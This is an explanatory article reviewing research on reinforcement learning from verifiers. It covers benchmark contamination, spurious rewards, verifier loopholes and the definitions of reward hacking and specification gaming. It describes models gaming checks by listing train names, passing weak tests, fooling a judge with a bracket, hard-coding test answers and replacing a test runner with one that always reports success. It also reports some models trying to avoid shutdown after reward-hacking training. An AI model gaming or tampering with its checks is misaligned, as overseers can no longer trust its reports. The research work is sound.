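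Finally, Yan and colleagues tried to strengthen and weaken the effect. In each layer, they chose ten highly active neurons, favouring those that promote the tokens of the correct answer, and scaled their activity up or down. In layer 18, scaling it down lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points, and scaling it up raised accuracy by 4.4 points. The gain is not very surprising, since boosting neurons linked to the correct answer should produce more correct answers. The lack of a consistent effect on LiveMathBench from the same procedure is better evidence.

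A more selective version turned neurons down only when a detector flagged a problem as apparently memorised. Training had changed the answers to 128 MATH-500 problems from wrong to right. The detector flagged 79 of these problems, and turning the neurons down made 19 of the 79 answers wrong again. The other 60 stayed right, either because the intervention was too weak to block recall or because they did not depend on recall. The detector flagged no problems in LiveMathBench or the 2025 AIME.

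The newer Qwen3-8B shows part of the same pattern. It gained a lot from incorrect rewards and could complete shortened problems. But training changed its recall less, and patching gave results more like Llama's, with no peak in the middle layers. For newer Qwen models, then, the evidence of contamination is stronger than the evidence for one particular retrieval mechanism.

### How can noise push in one direction?

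Contamination would explain why the model has memorised answers that could raise its score, but a random reward should push it towards those answers as often as away from them. Shao and colleagues attribute the net push towards them to clipping, which limits how far one batch of answers can change the model in GRPO.

With the usual setting, clipping takes effect once a token's probability has moved more than 20% from its value at the start of the batch. If the probability has risen that far, answers with a positive advantage no longer raise it, but answers with a negative advantage still lower it, so on average it moves back down. If it has fallen that far, it moves back up for the same reason.

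A token with a probability of 0.02 can cross both clipping limits, 0.016 and 0.024. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping can therefore raise this token's probability but never lower it, so over many updates the model should become more likely to write what it already tended to write.

In Qwen2.5-Math, one such habit is writing Python code while solving a problem, although the model cannot run it. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained code. Of the answers with code, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share containing code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to 59.5%, which is about half of the actual gain.

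Shao and colleagues tested the link between code and accuracy by making models begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.0 points, while the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.6. When they rewarded only answers without code, rewarding format no longer helped Qwen, but rewarding incorrect answers still gave the full gain on MATH-500, so code is only part of the explanation. The role of code is also compatible with contamination, because when Wu and colleagues gave Qwen shortened problems, some of the solutions they drew out contained Python too.

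Wu and colleagues accept the argument about clipping and apply it to memorised answers, which consist of the high-probability tokens that clipping favours. The two papers differ over what clipping strengthens.

### Does clipping cause the gains?

When Shao and colleagues turned off clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though single runs sometimes rose or fell sharply by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, but their runs without clipping often improved, and some with clipping got worse.

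They also calculated that clipping was too weak to matter. In their runs it affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But this comparison ignores direction. Under a random reward the ordinary part averages out to zero, so a much smaller correction that always pointed the same way could still add up over hundreds of steps. The conflicting runs are therefore stronger evidence against the clipping explanation than this calculation is.

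Chen and colleagues found that entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different answers, fell with clipping and rose without it. Lower entropy means the model is more certain. Accuracy could improve in either case, so greater certainty cannot explain all the gains. Greater certainty can also do harm. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on a harder set of problems, which it more often got wrong, its accuracy fluctuated without lasting improvement.

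Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. Suppose n of the G answers in a group are correct. Compared with accurate rewards, random ones cost the correct answers, on average, this much total advantage (before division by the standard deviation):

n(G − n) / G

In a group of 16 answers, the loss of advantage is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if either fourteen or two are. In every case, the loss equals all the advantage that accurate rewards would have given the correct answers, so their average advantage is zero however strong the model is. The formula can explain why the scores of strong models fluctuate less, but not why they rise.

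In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers improved under random rewards. In a run without clipping, its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score collapsed. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, did not make similar gains. The researchers conclude that contamination cannot account for the improvement, but they also say that both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 show contamination on MATH-500. Their results suggest that contamination is not enough to produce the gains, but leave open whether it is necessary.

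Gains outside mathematics are harder to attribute to leaked MATH-500 problems. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped Llama on two kinds of logic task, Operation and Counterfactual, but not on the others it tested. A random reward can therefore raise scores outside the Qwen family, at least on some tasks.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, calls the cause an open question because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The effect itself is also in some doubt. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Shao and colleagues do not claim that the random reward taught Qwen any mathematics, and in the 2026 revision of their paper they warn that gains of this size can occur without any real improvement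 in capability.

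## What happens when the verifier accepts answers the task did not intend?

Most real verifiers err systematically. They accept some kind of answer that their designers would have rejected, so a model earns the reward every time it gives one. Experiments in logic, code and mathematics show that training with such a verifier can stop a model from improving at the task, make it much worse, or merely inflate its training score.

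### Naming the trains

In the puzzles used by Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, a model reads a description of some trains and must write a rule that explains which of them go east. In the simplest example there are two trains. Train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. The intended answer, in the notation of logic programming, is

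`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).`

This means that a train T goes east if it has a car C and C is red. But a model can also answer

`eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).`

This gives each train's direction and explains nothing. A verifier that checks only whether every train gets the right direction accepts both answers.

Such a verifier is a sensible choice because the same rule can be written in many ways. Its conditions can come in a different order, or its variables can have other names, so comparing the answer with a stored rule would reject many correct answers.

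To tell the two kinds of answer apart, Helff and colleagues devised Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT), which works as follows:

1. The model answers the puzzle once.
2. A program checks whether the answer gives every train the right direction.
3. The program renames every train and car, so that train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1. The colours, the other properties and the directions stay the same.
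4. The program checks the original answer against the renamed puzzle.

The rule about red cars still works because t1 has a red car, but the list fails because the renamed puzzle contains no train0. An answer that passes the check in step 2 but fails the one in step 4 counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the answer, so researchers can use it on models whose inner workings are secret.

IPT detects only shortcuts that depend on names. A rule that identified each eastbound train by its exact combination of colours and lengths would pass both checks, even though it would still just list the individual trains.

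### Which models took the shortcut?

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles across 20 levels of difficulty. The models they classed as trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Mistral's Ministral models, produced no shortcuts. The others produced 498, 458 of them on the ten hardest levels. GPT-5 Mini produced 0 shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

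GPT-5 Nano alone produced 368 shortcuts. On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, it listed trains 184 times out of 250 and found a proper rule only 3% of the time. Some models wrote the list as a rule in which a train goes east if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on. Helff and colleagues suspect that training encouraged the models to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the task required a rule, and this was the easiest way to write one.

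The contrast between the two groups of models is weak evidence that RLVR causes the shortcuts. OpenAI does not publish its training methods in detail, so Helff and colleagues had to presume which of its models were trained with RLVR. Only about half of the Ministral models' answers were valid in the required notation, which left fewer chances for a shortcut to pass. Two OLMo models that were certainly trained with RLVR produced no shortcuts, while a third, which had more RLVR training, produced 13.

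By July 2026, the online *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* had 56 entries for the same puzzles, each for one model at one setting. Thirty of these entries had no shortcuts, including those for newer models such as GPT-5.4 Mini, Kimi-K2.5, GLM-4.7 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, which found a proper rule for 81% of the puzzles. OpenAI's models account for 97% of the shortcuts on the leaderboard, so the cause seems more likely to be something about how OpenAI trained certain models than RLVR in general.

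The effect of reasoning effort is also less regular than GPT-5 Mini's results suggest:

| Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 | 32 | 83 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70 | 368 | 325 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4 | 57 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 5 | 4 |

(The paper's text gives 84 for GPT-5 Mini, but its table and the leaderboard give 83.) Shortcuts became more common from low to medium effort in all four models, then less common at high effort in three. Even for GPT-5 Mini, going from low to high effort added about three times as many correct rules as shortcuts.

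### Two copies of one model

Helff and colleagues got better evidence about the cause from an experiment in which they controlled the training. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the train puzzles with the same settings, but rewarded one using the ordinary check and the other using the check on the renamed puzzle.

For about 250 steps, the first copy did equally well on both checks. Then its score on the ordinary check kept rising while its score on renamed puzzles levelled off. By step 500 the two scores were about 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum of 10. The second copy's scores stayed together throughout.

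Because only the verifier differed, this is good evidence that the ordinary check taught the model to use names, but it comes from a single pair of runs on one kind of puzzle with a fairly small model. The first copy stopped improving at finding rules that survive renaming, but it did not get worse.

### Three tests per program

Code tests usually let through honest mistakes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied MBPP, a public set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. Suppose an exercise asks for the largest number in a list, and all three tests use positive numbers. A program that starts its comparison at zero passes all three, but returns zero for a list of negative numbers. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise to catch such mistakes.

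Zhang trained a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 exercises, using the original tests for the reward in one arm and the MBPP+ tests in the other. Each arm had five runs of 400 steps. Before seeing any results, Zhang preregistered the analysis for the main comparison and the size of difference that would matter.

The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the stricter MBPP+ tests. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the MBPP+ tests, and found that 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed because an MBPP+ test was faulty, used an invalid input, timed out or required a convention that the program did not follow. The share of wrong programs was 69% under Zhang's first auditing rules and fell as closer checks cleared more programs. A stricter verifier can thus have its own conventions, and treating every failed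 test as proof of a wrong program would have roughly doubled the count of wrong programs.

On exercises that neither arm had trained on, the arm with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher. The upper confidence bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance. The average difference was also within that limit for two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta.

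The experiment rules out a large loss of ability, but this bound is less reassuring because the models improved little in training. The Qwen model's scores on new exercises rose by only about two points, and a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of that gain.

### Selecting errors and learning to exploit them

Zhang argues that the difference is small because training selected errors the models already made. Under selection, the verifier accepts a steady share of a model's ordinary mistakes, whereas under learned exploitation that share grows because each update makes the accepted mistakes more common. Total inflated reward can be the same in both cases, so Zhang tracked the share over time and compared it with the models' outputs before training.

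In the first quarter of training, 14.5% of the rewarded programs failed the MBPP+ tests, compared with 15.2% in the last quarter, a rise that could be due to chance. Zhang also trained the other two models for 800 steps and found no growth, although the test on Meta's model could easily have missed a modest rise. Zhang then took programs from the untrained models that passed the original tests and looked for 11 wrong outputs that had often earned a reward during training. Nine were at least as common before training as after it.

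The way GRPO calculates advantages helps explain this. Suppose a model writes eight programs for an exercise. Three are correct, one is wrong but passes the tests, and four fail. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so all four accepted programs have an advantage of +1. Training makes the wrong program more likely, but it reinforces each correct program equally, so the wrong one does not necessarily become more likely relative to them.

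On a hard train puzzle, by contrast, suppose one of eight answers lists the trains and none of the others contains a working rule. The list then has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, so only the shortcut is reinforced. This is consistent with shortcuts being concentrated in the harder levels, where correct rules were rare.

A shortage of correct answers can't be the full explanation, because Zhang's models had one too. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was wrong, yet the errors did not spread. A likely reason is that each error worked on only one exercise. Starting a comparison at zero does not help with reversing a string, but listing names works on every train puzzle. Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment showed the same contrast between isolated and shared errors.

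Learned exploitation can start from behaviour the model already produces. The OLMo model must have listed trains occasionally before the reward could make it do so regularly. The two cases differ in whether the behaviour becomes more frequent during training.

### A judge that accepted a bracket

Exploitation can take a long time to appear. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) compared verifiers for mathematics. More than 99% of the answers accepted by verifiers made of hand-written rules were correct. But these verifiers also rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, because rules often fail to recognise equivalent answers such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". They rejected correct answers more often when the model was stronger.

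Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck every answer that the rule-based verifier had rejected. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with this combined verifier, its average on six mathematics benchmarks peaked at 57.3%, compared with 55.0% with the rule-based verifier alone.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small judge. On a fixed collection of answers, it recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%, and a smaller share of the answers it approved were wrong. But it did worse as a source of reward. After about 450 iterations, the reward rose sharply, with no such improvement when GPT-4o, a stronger judge, graded answers to the same training problems. Qwen had learned to give answers such as a single opening bracket or a long stretch of gibberish, which the fine-tuned judge accepted as correct. Qwen's benchmark average never exceeded 55.6%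 and later collapsed.

The judge had much the same weakness before fine-tuning. Meaningless symbols fooled it 24% of the time before and 30% after, yet Qwen exploited only the fine-tuned version. Huang and colleagues suspect that their model was too weak to discover how to exploit the original. Chance may also have contributed. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment with another judge in which five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers, although the runs differed only in their random seeds. A single run without exploitation therefore doesn't show that a judge is safe to train against.

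A judge that gave its verdict without first writing out any reasoning was more reliable. Its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts throughout training. Huang and colleagues think written reasoning gives a misleading answer more opportunity to influence the judge.

### Longer programs

Zhang's exercises take a few lines of code, and the models were tiny by current standards. There is more evidence on larger software tasks that weak tests hold a model back. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,861 tasks from three public collections, in which a model must repair a fault in real software. The researchers had a language model write plausible but wrong repairs, and in 5,351 tasks (30%) at least one passed the tests and earned the full reward.

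In another 1,233 tasks, the tests required behaviour that was not in the description of the fault. Such tests are another form of label convention, because a model can meet every requirement in the description and still receive no reward.

When Liu and colleagues strengthened the weak tests, their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model appeared to master fewer of its training tasks but did better on new ones. Zhang did not find this result on short exercises. Some of the benefit may have come from the extra tasks that the repairs made usable, but the result suggests that inflated reward can accompany reduced learning when tasks are long enough to allow many wrong solutions.

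Fully trained coding agents have a related problem. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents such as Codex and Claude Code on building 30 pieces of software, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests that covered each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the features as a real user would. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones, depending on how it searched for solutions. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up stored answers to the visible tests.

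The gap grew with the length of the reference program, and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase. Stronger models had smaller but nonzero gaps.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. An honest programmer who implemented each feature correctly but made mistakes connecting them would also produce a gap, and longer programs have more connections to get wrong. The lookup table is clear evidence of a shortcut, but the average gap includes both shortcuts and ordinary bugs. The study tested agents after training, so it cannot show whether RL made the gap larger.

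### When does a weak verifier do damage?

A verifier's error rate at the start of training poorly predicts how training will turn out. Egashira and colleagues showed this in *Checking the Checkers* by making an arithmetic verifier accept any answer that contained a chosen word. The trained model's accuracy was 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% when the verifier made no errors.

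To use "Certainly", the model only had to open its answer with the word, and it could then do the sum as before. To use "python", it wrote code that it could not run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues capture this difference in a quantity they call conditional advantage:

C(t) = average of A\*(y) over the sampled answers y that contain t

Here t is the trigger, such as a word, and A\* is the advantage an answer would have under a faultless verifier. C(t) is positive if answers with the trigger are right more often than the model's other answers to the same questions. Accuracy collapsed when a trigger was common at the start and had a negative C(t), and levelled off too low when C(t) was positive. Soon almost every answer contained the trigger and earned the reward, so the model had nothing left to learn from.

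A verifier that accepted fewer wrong answers could even lead to lower accuracy. When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, accuracy levelled off. When it accepted close wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, accuracy ended up lower, even though the range of accepted wrong answers was halved. This was probably because the reward now pushed every estimate in the same direction.

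Triggers that were rare at first and had a negative C(t) usually died out. The bracket in Huang and colleagues' experiment did not, although it must have been rare and was never a right answer. But on problems that Qwen could not solve, a bracket would have been the only answer in its group to earn a reward, like the list of trains on a hard puzzle. *Checking the Checkers* similarly reports that models that could rewrite their own tests returned to cheating most readily when honest solutions seldom earned a reward.

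A weak verifier is therefore most dangerous when one trick works across many tasks, lets the model skip the work, and has few correct answers to compete with. The bracket met all three conditions, and accuracy collapsed. Each error in Zhang's exercises was specific to one task, and the errors inflated the score with little measurable loss. The verifier's error rate still has some influence. In one study that *Checking the Checkers* covers, judges that were right at most 81% of the time made a model worse, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it.

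The evidence for these conditions is narrow. Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The conditions also concern verifiers that accept too much, whereas a wrong reference answer also makes the verifier reject the right one. In another experiment from the same survey, researchers replaced correct reference answers with a model's own mistakes. Accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when a tenth of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were, even though the model had no trick to discover. A mislabeled X-ray is more like this case than like a weak code test, which still gives a correct program full reward.

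## Is this reward hacking, specification gaming or ordinary overfitting?

Researchers have several names for a model scoring well without doing what its developers wanted, and some use them almost interchangeably. Wang and colleagues list specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and reward tampering as synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking. Other researchers separate the terms, which is useful because each then refers to a different source of failure, such as the reward, the choice of training cases or the model's memorization of individual examples.

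### Meeting the letter of an objective

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that meets an objective as written without achieving the outcome its designer intended. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block upside down instead. The paper also compares specification gaming to a student copying someone else's homework to get the right answers.

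The definition depends on what the designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and helped it win, and they know of no objective way to separate good surprises from bad ones. Similarly, a chest X-ray model that follows CheXpert's convention, errors included, would satisfy a hospital that wants to reproduce CheXpert's labels but not one that wants diagnoses.

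### When is a reward hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, replaced the designer's intentions with a second reward function, the true reward. They call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the first and lowers the second:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Here J is the average reward a policy earns, and π and π′ are two policies. At the hypothetical hospital whose labels are right 80% of the time, switching from the truthful policy to the one that follows the labelling convention raises the proxy reward from 0.80 to 1.00 and lowers the true reward from 1.00 to 0.80. This pair of reward functions is therefore hackable.

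The condition for reward hacking, that a change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, is easy to meet. A single wrong label in a dataset is enough, because a policy that copies that label and is truthful everywhere else gets more proxy reward and less true reward than a fully truthful policy. Skalse and colleagues proved that if all possible policies are allowed, including those that choose at random, a pair of rewards avoids this condition only if both rank every policy in the same order or one of them is the same for every policy.

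The verdict can change if only some policies are possible. Suppose the hospital's wrong labels are random, so that no available policy can predict which ones are wrong. A policy that is right with probability a then matches the label with probability

0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6a

With random label noise, this value rises whenever a does, so the two rewards rank the policies identically and the pair is unhackable unless the model memorises individual training images. A regular labelling rule makes the reward hackable even without memorisation.

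Hackability describes a pair of rewards, the proxy and the true reward, and a model trained on a hackable proxy may never exploit it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore defines when hacking has occurred. The proxy and the true reward must first be correlated over the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before RL. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy then leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

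By this definition, two identical models can be classified differently. Suppose a model learns the hospital's convention and is correct for 80% of patients after training. It has hacked the reward if it was correct for 90% before training, but not if it was correct for 70%. The proxy and the true reward are positively correlated in both cases, at about 0.41 and 0.57 respectively. A developer can use the definition to determine whether the old model was better than the new one, but not how much better the new one could have been with accurate labels.

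The choice of base policy also matters for ChexReason, if its score on the NIH images stands in for the true reward. GRPO lowered that score relative to the SFT model, which would count as hacking, but not relative to the original MedGemma.

### Overfitting and shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies what a model has learned by the kinds of data it does well on. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but fails on new ones from the same source. A model that has learned a shortcut does well on both but fails on data that differ in a way that should not matter. A model that has learned the intended solution does well on all three.

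"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons swapped corners. It had learned the positions, and nothing in the training pictures could have shown that shape mattered instead.

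Geirhos and colleagues see reward hacking as the form that shortcuts take in reinforcement learning, and mention a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing. A labelling convention fits their scheme less well because the correct answer can change under a different hospital's rules, whereas in the experiment with stars and moons, the correct label for a star was the same wherever it appeared. A lower score under the new rules is therefore evidence of a shortcut only if those rules are closer to the intended task than the old ones.

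### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A model can also learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) trained an agent to reach a coin in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

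In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) say that the feedback is wrong in specification gaming, whereas in goal misgeneralization it is correct but fits more than one goal. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model is still capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a better prompt or a little fine-tuning would quickly get it to perform well. Otherwise the failure is a lack of skill.

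It can be hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred without knowing what the training rewarded. Shah and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that offered detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If its training had included few harmful questions, the model may have learned to be informative and applied that to a new kind of request. If the people rating its answers had preferred informative replies even to harmful questions, the reward was flawed. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had been inconsistent, so Shah and colleagues left the case undecided.

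*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both failures can happen together, and X-ray labels can lead to both. If a patient has a collapsed lung and a chest drain, the label Pneumothorax is correct, but a model could learn to look for the drain instead of the collapsed lung. The label can also be wrong, if the labelling program misread the report. Langosco and colleagues write that goal failures and capability failures are hard to tell apart in supervised learning. Labelling X-rays is closer to supervised learning than to playing a video game, because the model gives one answer per image.

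### Four hard cases

Each concept has a question that helps to identify it:

| Concept | Question |
|---|---|
| Overfitting | Does the score fall on fresh cases from the same dataset? |
| Shortcut learning | Does the score hold on those cases but fall when an irrelevant cue changes? |
| Specification gaming | Did training reward answers that the designer would have rejected? |
| Goal misgeneralization | Was the reward right in training, and the learned goal wrong elsewhere? |
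| Reward tampering | Did the model interfere with the verifier instead of satisfying it? |

Skalse and colleagues treat reward tampering, in which an agent corrupts the process that produces its reward, as a special case of reward hacking. The models that edited their own solution checker in Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzles were tampering. None of the four cases below involves tampering, so telling them apart depends on the other questions.

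| Case | Does the score hold on fresh cases? | Did training reward unwanted answers? | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| An X-ray model follows CheXpert's labels | Yes, under the same rules | Yes, where the labels are wrong | Specification gaming |
| A model lists the trains | Yes, under the same check | Yes | Specification gaming |
| A model recalls a mathematics answer | No, on problems it has never seen | No, the answer is correct | Overfitting, hidden by contamination |
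| A wrong program passes weak tests | Yes, on similarly weak tests | Yes | A faulty reward and mostly ordinary errors |

The first row describes a model that has learned the convention, and it is uncertain how far ChexReason did. The terms also fit particular behaviours better than whole models, because one model could show several of these behaviours. Reproducing a wrong label is specification gaming, and detecting a drain instead of a collapsed lung is a shortcut. Writing "Lung Opacity" where the NIH label is "Infiltration" may be a mismatch between two vocabularies rather than a failure.

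The habit of listing trains is not overfitted, because it earns a reward on every new puzzle unless the verifier renames the trains. Each list does look overfitted, since it fits only the trains in its own puzzle. The model that Helff and colleagues trained on the ordinary check got no worse at finding real rules, so this was not reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The verifier was still hackable, because a model that listed the trains every time would have earned full marks without finding any rules.

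Researchers would probably disagree most about how to classify the memorised mathematics answers. Qwen could complete more than half of the problems in MATH-500 but none in a newer benchmark, which is ordinary overfitting. MATH-500 did not reveal the overfitting because its problems were not new to the model. The model also had nothing to game when the reward was random.

A reward for correct answers changes this, because recalling an answer then earns the same reward as working it out. Krakovna and colleagues give the similar example of a student who copies homework, and Geirhos and colleagues count passing an exam by rote learning as shortcut learning. Wang and colleagues classify memorised solution patterns and benchmark gaming as reward hacking, placing them on the second of four levels that range from padding answers with features that raters like to tampering with tests. These descriptions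 are compatible if they apply to different stages. The model overfitted during its earlier training, and a reward that was the same for recall and reasoning then reinforced the result.

In the last case the reward was plainly wrong. Krakovna and colleagues' definition covers both a faulty program that passes weak tests and a program that returns stored expected outputs without computing them. Neither program interferes with the verifier, so checking for tampering does not distinguish a mistake from a trick. Zhang's test of whether the behaviour becomes more common during training is a better guide, and it pointed mostly to ordinary mistakes.

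### Is "exploit" the right word?

One view is that the model did what it was rewarded for and the fault is in the labels. Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to how people specify the task, not to a flaw in the RL algorithm. They even consider it a good sign when an algorithm being tested finds a loophole. An X-ray model's training data may not show which labels are wrong, just as the training data in the star and moon experiment did not show that shape mattered.

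"Exploit" can also suggest that a model distinguishes the task from the reward and chooses the reward. OpenAI uses the narrower term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Berger and colleagues reported no evidence of reward-seeking in ChexReason. The model could learn to match the labels without it, since GRPO makes rewarded answers more likely whether or not the model represents the source of the reward.

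The other side replies that this defence would excuse every case of specification gaming. The robot arm that flipped the Lego block also did what it was rewarded for, and it had no separate information about stacking. None of the definitions by Krakovna, Skalse or Laidlaw and their colleagues requires intent. If the term applies to the robot arm, it should also apply to a model that has learned a hospital's labelling errors.

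The second argument classifies the cases better, but the first is right about where to look for the cause. The cases do differ, though, in what information the model had. Helff and colleagues' prompt asked for a rule that captured a pattern in the trains' attributes, so answering with a list of names went against the instructions as well as the designers' wishes. When an X-ray is mislabeled, usually only the image contradicts the label. The list of trains is therefore an exploit in a fairly strong sense, while the X-ray model's behavior is one only in the weak sense that its reward rose for the wrong reason.

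### Does reward hacking spread to other misbehaviour?

Some researchers worry that a model that learns to cheat for reward will also misbehave in unrelated situations, a pattern called emergent misalignment. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues used SFT to train models on 1,073 conversations in which an assistant games a harmless scoring rule, for example by writing a poor answer full of the phrases that earn points. One of the models, GPT-4.1, then sometimes fantasised about dictatorship or tried to avoid being shut down. Training on the dataset's coding examples alone did not have this effect.

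Anthropic reported similar results from RL in 2025. Its models learned to cheat on the company's coding tasks and then misbehaved on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with models that anyone can download (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). The models usually learned to cheat, but their wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One of the worst models had a misalignment rate of 65% on a test in which it could frame a colleague for breaking the rules, but at most 5.5% on the three other tests reported for it.

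Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and the prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as quitting before the tests ran. The models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on other evaluations. Models trained on a version without the loopholes did not, so programming practice alone cannot explain the change.

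When the training prompt described reward hacking as acceptable, the models still cheated but scored about the same on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the same idea before RL by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as helpful to developers. The model endorsed the idea when asked, but after RL it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. They suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between reward hacking and misbehaviour.

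Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks showed essentially no other misbehaviour. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a wide range of these tasks without telling the models about the loopholes. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, and it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. Cheating carried over to some new tasks, mostly similar ones. The models still showed essentially no other misbehaviour after further training with a prompt that condemned cheating in the strongest terms.

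Both models did become broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov used SFT on examples of bad behaviour. The difference may come from the variety of tasks, which could teach a collection of tricks instead of a general disposition, or from RL that was too weak. Khalifa and colleagues also found that cheating spread to unfamiliar kinds of task, and they distinguish reward hacking from other forms of misalignment because it can arise in otherwise well-behaved models. These studies give good evidence that learning to cheat on some tasks can lead a model to cheat on others, but whether it leads to worse behaviour seems to depend on the model and its training.

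None of these experiments trained a model to follow a hospital's labelling convention and then looked for wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny's is probably the closest, because their tests were wrong and one of the hacks was to return the incorrect outputs needed to pass the tests. But their prompt told the model about the hack, whereas an X-ray label comes with no such hint. The effect of permission suggests that how far misbehaviour spreads depends on whether the model associates its behaviour with wrongdoing. If so, fitting labels should cause less misbehaviour elsewhere than open cheating does, though this might not hold for a model that could recognise the labels as wrong and gave them anyway.

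## Does reinforcement learning transfer worse than supervised fine-tuning?

Berger and colleagues' X-ray model did worse on NIH images after RL, but in the best-known comparison of the two training methods, RL transferred better. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, found that RL improved a model's performance under rules it had not trained on, while SFT nearly destroyed it. Later studies mostly find smaller differences, and not always in the same direction. They do not support a general rule that RL transfers worse. They disagree mainly about how badly SFT does, which depends heavily on what the SFT examples contain.

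### Cards and street directions

Chu and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a card game, the model must combine the values of four playing cards into an equation that equals 24, using each card once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where every hand contained at least one of them. In the second task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It answered with compass directions such as "northeast" in training and with relative ones such as "slightly right" in the test. The prompt always stated which rule applied.

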